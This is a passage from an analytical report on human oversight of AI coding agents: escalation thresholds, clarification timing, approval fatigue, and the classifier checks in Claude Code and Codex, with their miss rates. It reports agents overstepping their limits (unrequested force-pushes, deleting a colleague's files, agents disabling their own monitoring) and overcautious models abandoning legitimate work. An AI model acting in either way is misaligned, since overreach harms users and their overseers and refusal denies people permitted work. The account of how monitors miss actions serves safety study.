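The learned policy did better than either leaving the AI alone or keeping a human in constant control. It closed about 93% of the gap between the AI alone and the full-information benchmark, and about 75% of the corresponding gap for constant human control. When the human started in control, error tallies were essential, and the policy without them did worse than never handing over. The same tallies did not help two other learning algorithms, so the advantage depends on combining them with this learning method.

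When the AI started in control, the policy kept the human in charge 46% of the time. That share fell to 1% when the tendency of errors to cause further errors was half as strong, and rose to 74% when it was one and a half times as strong. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 75% to 125% of the standard figure reduced the human's share from 76% to 14%. An operator who misjudged either quantity could end up with far more or less supervision than the real system needs.

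All of these results come from simulation. Yan and colleagues have not tried the policy on a working agent or with a real supervisor, and the simulation's assumptions favour the policy, including that checking works and that the supervisor sees every error as it happens. In AgentLogs, reviewers identified the errors afterwards, sometimes from evidence that came later in the session. A live system would need to detect errors in time. Until it detects an error, the agent's record is the same as that of an agent working well, so the calculated rate stays at its base when it should be at its highest.

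## Systems that ask for help and people who interrupt them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people and agents divide the work in ordinary use rather than in simulation. In sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, researchers could follow the work from start to finish and see who stopped it and when. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email) from the interface through which customers build Anthropic's Claude models into their own products. These calls came from thousands of customers, but the researchers could not link them into sessions.

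### Approving less and interrupting more

Users of Claude Code could approve actions one by one or switch on full auto-approval and let the agent run. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users interrupted about 9%. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.)

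These trends are consistent because approving and interrupting are both ways to correct an agent. Someone who must approve each action can reject a bad one before it happens, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she turns approvals off, she can only correct the agent before it finishes by interrupting it.

The change of method probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Suppose experience doesn't change how often people interrupt with auto-approval on, or how often they interrupt with it off. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the average would rise from 5% to 9% as auto-approval goes from 20% to 40% of sessions only if people interrupted 21% of turns with it on and 1% with it off. Such a wide gap is possible, but Anthropic suggests other causes that may contribute. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and they may have a better sense of when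 to step in.

The figures also cannot separate the effect of experience from the traits of people who gain it quickly. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than others from the start to let an agent run.

A higher interruption rate does not necessarily mean a higher catch rate. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by their apparent reasons, and these were the most common reasons.

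| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The person had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
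| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The person wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

Only about a third of the human interruptions supplied context or corrected something, and many of the others had little to do with safety. One in nine of the agent's own stops was a request for approval. Stopping for a missing password is little evidence of good judgement, since the agent could not have continued without it.

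Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. A planning feature in Claude Code may also have prompted some of the questions.

In the customers' data, by contrast, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving each step is less practical when a task has many steps, and experienced users, who grant more freedom, may bring more of the complex tasks. Both percentages are upper bounds because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. When staff checked its labels by hand, it was nearly always right when it reported no involvement.

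Claude judged only 0.8% of the tool calls irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 300 calls and needed approval only for irreversible ones would interrupt its supervisor two or three times on average, instead of 300. The number would vary widely between jobs. The sample gives extra weight to long chains of routine calls, such as repeated file edits, and an agent that answers customers' emails would need approval far more often.

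The median unattended stretch, or turn, in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

All of this comes from one company's models, and mostly from software work, where people can test the results. Claude assigned the labels for complexity, risk and human involvement, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying customer data. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a default that required approval for every file write and shell command, so some newcomers may have approved each step only because they had not changed the setting. Anthropic changed the default in August 2026, after the study, so people who start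 now may behave differently.

### Setting the threshold from past cases

The escalation rule for deciding when an agent should ask for help needs a reliable probability of harm, but agents' own estimates are often poor. The statistical method *conformal prediction* solves part of this problem by using past cases with known answers to set the threshold. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that plan with a language model.

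In one of the paper's examples, a person tells a kitchen robot to place the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has two bowls, one plastic and one metal. The language model writes several possible next steps, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the probability it gives each option's letter becomes that option's score. The probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, and scoring single letters avoids this bias.

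To set the threshold, the designers collect N scenarios, label the right step in each and record the score the model gave it. They also choose an acceptable failure rate, ε. The threshold is the highest score that at least k of the right steps reached, where

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.

With 400 scenarios and a failure rate of 15%, k is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If 341 of the 400 right steps scored at least 0.25, and no higher score would do, the threshold is 0.25. (Ren and colleagues used a somewhat stricter setting, to be 99% sure that a lucky sample had not made the threshold too high.)

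In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose score reaches the threshold. It acts if exactly one option remains and asks for help otherwise. Suppose it gives a score of 0.62 to the plastic bowl, 0.30 to the metal bowl, and 0.05 and 0.03 to two other options. With a threshold of 0.25, both bowls remain, so the robot asks which one the person meant.

If the scores are instead 0.62, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.08, the best option is no more probable than before, but the robot acts because no other option passes the threshold. A simple cut-off on the top score would treat the two cases alike. A designer who tolerates fewer failures needs a lower threshold, so that more of the correct steps with low scores pass it. At 0.04, three of the four options in the first example would remain, and the robot would ask more questions overall.

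#### What the guarantee covers

The method guarantees that, over many new scenarios, the robot completes at least the chosen share of its tasks. It works because the robot can fail only when the right step scores below the threshold, and the calibration limits how often that happens. The guarantee holds even if the scores are not accurate probabilities, but a poorer model leads to more questions. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last letters on the list, the robot still met the target of 85% but needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

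The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same mix as the calibration set and the human answers correctly. The text given to the model must also describe all the relevant objects, and the robot must be able to carry out the step it chooses. In the kitchen tests, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time. The guarantee also applies only to the average across scenarios, so a robot that succeeds in 85% of them could still fail every time on one rare kind of request.

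The method must be extended for tasks with several steps, because each action changes the situations that follow. Ren and colleagues treat the whole sequence as one case and score it by its lowest-scoring correct step. The resulting threshold applies at every step. They tested this on a robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. Over 50 trials, it completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials, which is not far from constant guidance.

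Better language models would need less help, but two difficulties would remain for agents. An agent that starts on an unfamiliar code repository faces a different mix of cases from the one used to set its threshold for asking for help. The basic method, unlike the cost rule, also counts all failures equally, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as misplacing an apple.

### When a question comes too late

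An assistant can check a request for gaps before it starts work. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) uses a small trained classifier to separate clear coding requests from vague ones. Clear requests go straight to code generation, and vague ones go to a second model that writes clarifying questions. The classifier then checks the request again with the user's answers. This kind of check cannot find problems that appear only during the work, such as two files that contradict each other.

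How much a late answer helps depends on what was missing. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it at a chosen point during the work. They stopped the agents from asking questions so that only the timing varied. Some tasks lacked the goal, meaning what the agent was supposed to deliver, and others lacked an input, such as which data source to use. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that involve using software tools.

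| When the agent got the information | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Clarifying the goal 10% of the way through a task helped almost as much as complete instructions, but by the 70% mark it no longer helped. Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information keeps its value until about halfway. This overstates its benefit, since providing it at 30% or 50% raised the success rate by only three percentage points over never providing it. Their tasks on MCP-Atlas also took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark fell on the first or second action. It remains unclear whether an agent that works for a day has to ask about its goal in the first few minutes or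 the first two hours.

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline by how much work already depends on the missing fact:

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of actions so far that depended on it).

Suppose an agent is preparing a quarterly report and does not know whether the user means calendar or fiscal quarters. If 70% of its actions so far depended on that choice, an answer can be worth at most 30% of what it would have been worth at the start, and possibly less, because undoing the wrong work also takes effort. This would explain why late input information led to worse results than no input information on MCP-Atlas. But on repairs to real software, agents that learned a missing rule after 90% of the work had a success rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for agents that never learned it.

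The researchers then gave three models office tasks with missing information, in 100 sessions each, and let them ask questions freely. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". That seems harsh, because every task lacked information, although the agent could complete some of them without it. Asking late is the clearer fault, at least for questions about the goal. All three models are now old, and the sessions covered only seven basic tasks.

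### Knowing when to ask and doing it

A model may recognise that an action needs permission and still take it without asking. *DelegationBench* (October 2026) tested this by giving models an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In a second setting, it had to carry out the task with tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out tasks than when judging proposed actions. An operator who tests an agent only by questioning it about hypothetical actions will therefore expect it to ask more often than it does.

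Agreement with human annotators can also be misleading. The researchers wrote a simple keyword rule after seeing the benchmark, and it agreed with the annotators more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule matched the usual answer without responding to what made that answer right. When the researchers changed one important feature of a scenario and left the rest alone, its decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs.

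*DEPUTYBENCH* (November 2026) examines agents that handle business records and payments under conditions set by their employer. Once the leading models had looked at the records, they almost never took a consequential action without verifying that it was allowed. They more often erred by opening a protected record before checking whether they were permitted to. When the researchers told the agents which conditions to confirm, the agents found the relevant facts and applied the rules correctly, so the errors came from not looking for the rules in time.

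More caution alone does not solve the problem, because the most cautious models in that test abandoned between a third and nearly half of the legitimate work. The ranking also depends on whether looking at a record counts as a violation. Some models' scores change by more than 30 percentage points if harm from reading alone is not counted. Whether to count it is a value judgement, and a hospital and a shoe shop might reasonably decide differently.

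### Training better questions

An agent that asks about everything will never miss a necessary question, so training needs a measure that also counts the unnecessary ones. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the data company Scale AI, combines two shares. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that address a real obstacle, and recall is the share of the obstacles that the agent asks about. The combined score is

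2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five hidden obstacles. An agent that asks ten questions and uncovers four of them has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8, which gives a score of 0.53. An agent that asks one question and uncovers one obstacle scores 0.33. An agent that asks a hundred questions and uncovers all five scores 0.10.

The obstacles in this benchmark appear only as the agent explores the task. Scale AI found that some agents were confident in false beliefs and didn't notice that they lacked information. Others recognised that they were uncertain but made the mistake anyway, and others asked questions too broad to help. Researchers then trained a fairly small model, with 32 billion parameters, using a version of the benchmark's score as the reward. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and it also improved at kinds of work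 outside its training.

*CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to weigh the value of asking for clarification. The trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. An agent that always asked would score 100% on that measure, so accuracy across both vague and complete instructions is more informative. The trained agent correctly judged whether a question was needed in 83.95% of all cases. Other training methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in how often their agents judged correctly.

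A question is also wasted if the user cannot answer it. A shop owner can tell an agent which customers should get a discount, but probably not which database index to use. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies which missing information affects success across 700 incomplete software tasks, and which questions users can answer. It then rewards models for asking about information that affects success and that users can provide. Its agents question a simulated user before they start work.

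*SWE-Clar* (2026) tests a longer exchange, in which a coding agent questions a simulated client over several rounds and then builds the software. It scores what the agent learned about the requirements separately from whether the finished program works, so a misunderstanding isn't mistaken for bad programming. But the agent has explicit instructions to clarify the critical details, so the test measures how well it asks when told to. It doesn't cover the harder decision of whether to interrupt someone uninvited.

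### Guesses and assumed permission

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess instead of admitting that they do not know an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions on many topics. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon in late October 2026. The rate was 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at their highest effort settings. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November, also at the highest setting.

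These rates apply only to the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the rest, so it guessed wrong on about 5% of all questions. More accurate models do not always guess less. Carbon's accuracy was ten percentage points higher than Argon's, but its guessing rate was also higher.

The figures cover factual questions and do not measure how often agents act without asking. A model can decline to guess a historical date and still delete a folder without permission. Artificial Analysis also explains that its overall knowledge score does not penalize a model for declining to answer. Each question to a supervisor, however, takes up her time.

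Sometimes an agent does not ask because it thinks it already has permission. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had read routine instructions as permission for steps nobody intended (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). An uncertainty threshold does little to prevent this kind of mistake. If an agent told to tidy a repository gives a score of 0.95 to "the user wants this folder deleted", only one option remains and the agent goes ahead without asking. An approval gate on deletions would stop it regardless of its confidence.

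Gates of this kind still depend on the person who answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a user study in which participants wrote standing rules for what an agent could do and set most of them to "ask". When the agent later asked for permission, participants approved many actions that went beyond their original requests. Rules that settled the decision in advance could still help, but "ask" rules only postponed it until the agent was already working.

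## Approving every step compared with an automatic check

A coding agent that asks before every command gives its supervisor a chance to stop each harmful one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people do so. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

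The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode, an automatic check in which a language model judges the agent's actions, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, and the testers stopped 6 that it allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
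|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human approval to the automatic check would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. The commands the check missed may therefore also have been harder for people to recognise, although six is a small number to judge from.

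Under the escalation rule, a question to such a reviewer is worth little. In the folder example, a wrong deletion costs $5,000 and a question costs $4, so asking a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions pays when the chance of harm is above 0.6%. If the check has already allowed the action, her catch rate is only 5% and the threshold rises to about 1.5%. The check's approval also makes harm about nine times less likely, so asking her as well pays only if the chance of harm was at least roughly 12% before the check ran, far above the risk of an ordinary command.

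### Approval fatigue and automation bias

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through prompts quickly from the start.

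Fatigue cannot account for most of the misses, because even early in a session people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some misses probably come from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much and stop looking for evidence against it. If an agent has worked well for an hour, its next command looks sound too, and someone who has not followed the work has little else to judge it by. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks and did not look for evidence that would have exposed the fault. Sending fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but automation bias can affect even the first prompt of the day.

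Some prompts give even an attentive reader too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports fall into both groups). For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

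Reviewing an agent's code carefully, or knowing the risks, does not seem to make developers much less likely to approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. It was higher among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, at 70% compared with 43% among those who did not. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more, so the study adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the gap remained. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code did approve several risky types of action less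 freely. All of these figures are self-reports from volunteers.

A long record of approvals is also poor evidence of trust. In interviews and a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing prompts because they were short of time, tired or overloaded with information. The paper warns that people may approve repeatedly out of habit or to keep work moving. A tool that learned from past approvals which actions to allow could therefore allow actions that users had approved only because they were tired.

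People do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 participants without software backgrounds approved or denied every action in a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Only 18 prompts appeared, and seven concerned overreach, so a participant who had just denied one request had good reason to read the next. The 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment comes from a harder task, with a single dangerous command among many routine ones.

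### Single actions and whole plans

Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to take a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 3% as a sign that many people approve by reflex. On its own, the figure is weak evidence of this, because even a perfect reviewer would reject few requests if few were harmful, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The experiment is better evidence because the right answer there was always to refuse.

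The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them. It doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch, because someone may reject a safe plan simply because she prefers a different design. Users see a plan before the work starts, and it describes the work in terms of the goal, which they know better than anyone. Requests to approve a single command come in the middle of the work, often while the user is doing something else.

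Developers' reasons for stepping in support the same conclusion. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 54% when it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan reveals mistakes of direction while they are still easy to correct. In Gulati and colleagues' tests, clarifying the goal helped most in the first tenth of the work.

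Approving a plan cannot replace checking the commands, though, because someone who reads only the plan cannot catch a wrong folder name in a command. Errors in the plan itself may also be hard to notice. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using agents for everyday tasks, warns that language models can write plausible plans that mislead users, and that its participants may easily have overlooked convincing but wrong steps. It is reasonable to have a person judge the goal and the plan, and to have software check the hundreds of commands that follow.

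### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, divides actions into three tiers. The first covers actions that always go ahead, such as reading files, searching them, and running narrow types of command that the user has approved in advance. Auto mode disables approval rules so broad that they would let the agent run almost any code.

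The second tier covers edits to files inside the project. These go ahead without a check because the user can review them later through version control, which stores earlier versions of the files. The third tier covers everything else, including shell commands, requests to websites and changes to files outside the project. A classifier, which is a language model, decides whether to block these actions.

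The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it allows an action, the action runs. If it flags one, the second stage reviews the same material, reasons about it and gives a final answer. Most actions pass the filter, so the second stage runs only occasionally.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' results. Leaving out the explanations prevents them from swaying the classifier toward a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. But without the results, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up a job number, the classifier has no way to check whether the number came from a real list or the agent invented it.

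The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the action. In an example from Anthropic's configuration guide, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but a request to force-push a named branch does. A few kinds of action, such as sending confidential data outside the organisation, stay blocked whatever the user says.

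#### What happens after a block

When the automatic check blocks an action, a person is usually not involved. Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach rather than try to get around the decision. The agent can also ask the user for permission. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* adds that the user receives a notification and can retry the action with manual approval.

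After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code starts prompting the user again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. In the March design, the run ended if nobody was available to answer. According to the current documentation, the agent continues without the blocked action.

Random false alarms would almost never reach these limits. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions, independently of one another, it would take 5,000 actions on average to produce twenty false alarms, and the chance that any given three consecutive actions were all blocked would be about one in 16 million. Repeated blocks therefore tend to share a cause. Anthropic says the classifier usually lacks information about the user's systems, such as which servers belong to her company. The limits count all blocks equally, so one attempt to wipe a production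 database brings in a person no sooner than one suspicious download.

If the user is asked about every action the filter blocks, protection again depends on how often she catches overreach. The study of 113 people without software backgrounds included a group of 44 whose agent worked behind an automatic filter. The filter allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time, so only 54% of the overreach was stopped, even though the filter had flagged all of it.

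#### Error rates

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted.

| | Sound actions blocked | Overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower second stage removes about 19 in 20 false alarms, but lets another tenth of the harmful actions through. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common harmful actions are. Suppose a false alarm wastes $1 of the agent's time and a missed harmful action costs $5,000. The second stage pays for itself only if fewer than about one action in 6,400 is harmful. A false alarm can cost this little because a blocked agent usually finds another way to do the task. If each false alarm stopped the work until a person answered, a looser check would be easier to justify.

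With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also come from sessions where an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push.

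The classifier's miss rate was 17% in March and 11% in the experiment with testers. The lower rate does not show that the classifier improved, because the testers' commands were clearly dangerous, while the March cases were misjudgements by agents that were trying to help.

### OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar check called Auto-review. The agent works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without approval. A second agent, rather than the user, reviews requests to do anything outside the sandbox, such as connect to a website.

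Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that interruptions usually fall by a factor of about 200.

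| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What goes ahead without review | Reading, edits inside the project, narrow approved commands | Anything the sandbox permits |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible updates and the results of its tools |
| Can the reviewer investigate? | No | Yes, with read-only checks, though it rarely does |
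| After a denial | The agent looks for a safer way or asks | The same |
| After repeated denials | Prompts resume after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

OpenAI's *Auto-review* also lets a user overrule a denial. Her approval covers one retry of exactly that action, and the reviewer may deny it again if the organisation's policy does not let users override that kind of denial. If routine actions go to review too often, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox before making the reviewer less strict.

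In tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. This figure is not comparable with either of Anthropic's, because each company wrote or collected its own cases. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This is a good sign for convenience but weak evidence of safety, since the users may have approved some of them without reading them. Trębacz and colleagues caution that people have misled the reviewer in tests and that it never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox.

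### Limits that the user never stated

An independent test gives less favourable results for both products. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale files from a range of experiments but does not say whose. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but it proposes to delete a colleague's files and the automatic check approves the deletion.

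The checks approved 54% of such out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (13 of 24), 93% in Codex (78 of 84) and 80% in Qwen Code (28 of 35). They also blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted actions, so there was no clear sign that they could tell out-of-scope actions from permitted ones. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope cases, the action broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the checks could not enforce it.

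Yang and colleagues then added to each request one sentence stating which environment, owner and project the agent was allowed to touch. With that sentence, the checks missed far fewer of the same recorded actions.

| Share of out-of-scope actions approved | Original request | With the limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% |

(The first column differs slightly from the figures above because the researchers ran the checks again, and the same check does not always give the same answer.) False alarms also fell, from 42% to 2% for Claude Code. Replacing the model behind the check with a stronger one did not solve the problem. Misses did not fall for Codex and Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell to one in 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage. The product treats a refusal as a block, so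 false alarms rose sharply.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checks. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. One sentence from the user before the work began was more effective than any later approval. However, the researchers derived these sentences from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. A real user may not think of the colleague's files until the agent is about to delete them.

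The remaining misses in Codex raise the question of whether such a check should only limit harm or also enforce the limits of the user's authority. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how much harm it could do. When the limits were stated, among out-of-scope actions it rated low in authorisation, it blocked all those it rated high in risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium in risk. Its stated reasons usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. A rule based only on expected loss would often approve such actions too. But a colleague whose files were deleted might reasonably object that the user had no right to delete them, even if they are easy to restore.

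### The case for replacing the human

Anthropic's experiment compares its check with testers who had little at stake, since they were not working on their own projects and a wrong approval would not have harmed them. A developer who sees a command aimed at her own customer database may review it more carefully. But she may also be busier, more used to the tool and more eager to finish, so the experiment could either understate or overstate how carefully developers review commands in their own work. Wu and colleagues found that developers on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers, which gives little support to the idea that higher stakes make people careful.

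The experiment also reports an average across testers, each of whom saw one dangerous command. The results therefore can't show whether every tester would catch one in seven such commands or one tester in seven would catch them all. Someone who catches them all would do worse by handing approval to the check. Anthropic concedes in its March article that the check is arguably a regression for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

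Many users, though, had already stopped reviewing. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission prompts at some point or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had given Codex blanket permission for a class of commands. A check that stops 83% or 89% of harmful actions is much better than no review, which is the strongest reason to make it the default.

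Anthropic sells the product that its experiment favours, and a check that interrupts less also lets customers run its models for longer. The company used an outside vendor and published the raw counts, which helps, but it chose the test and reported no false alarm rate for the testers or for the check in those sessions. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI tools, responded the day after the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepts that the check is better than constant approval but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

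Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker than the evidence from the experiment. In May and June 2026, it examined sessions flagged by its safety systems, from accounts whose holders had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm (grade 7 or above) that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

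These users chose their own mode, and some may choose manual approval because they are about to work on a production database, where a mistake is serious whoever reviews it. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Flagged sessions with serious harm would then make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking. Anthropic did not publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode, so the comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer but does not establish it.

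Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The escalation rule supports this despite a human catch rate of 13.6%. If a mistake would cost $5 million, a $4 question to a reviewer who catches only 5% of what the check missed is worthwhile whenever the remaining chance of harm is above about one in 65,000. Her review is added to the check, so her poor catch rate does no harm as long as she cannot approve what the check has blocked.

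Claude Code users can write a rule that certain actions always require their approval. The rule applies before the classifier runs, and auto mode handles everything else. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Someone who answers three such questions a week, about a system she knows, is in a very different position from a tester on her fiftieth prompt. She may read each one properly, or she may have come to rely on the automatic check and lost practice at judging commands herself. Anthropic's experiment did not test this combination of user rules and automatic checks.

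## What happens when an absent supervisor is called back

The usual plan for automation is that a machine does the routine work and a person takes over when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about process plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this plan tends to defeat itself. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operator. The operator kept the rare, difficult cases but lost the easy, frequent work that had been practice for them.

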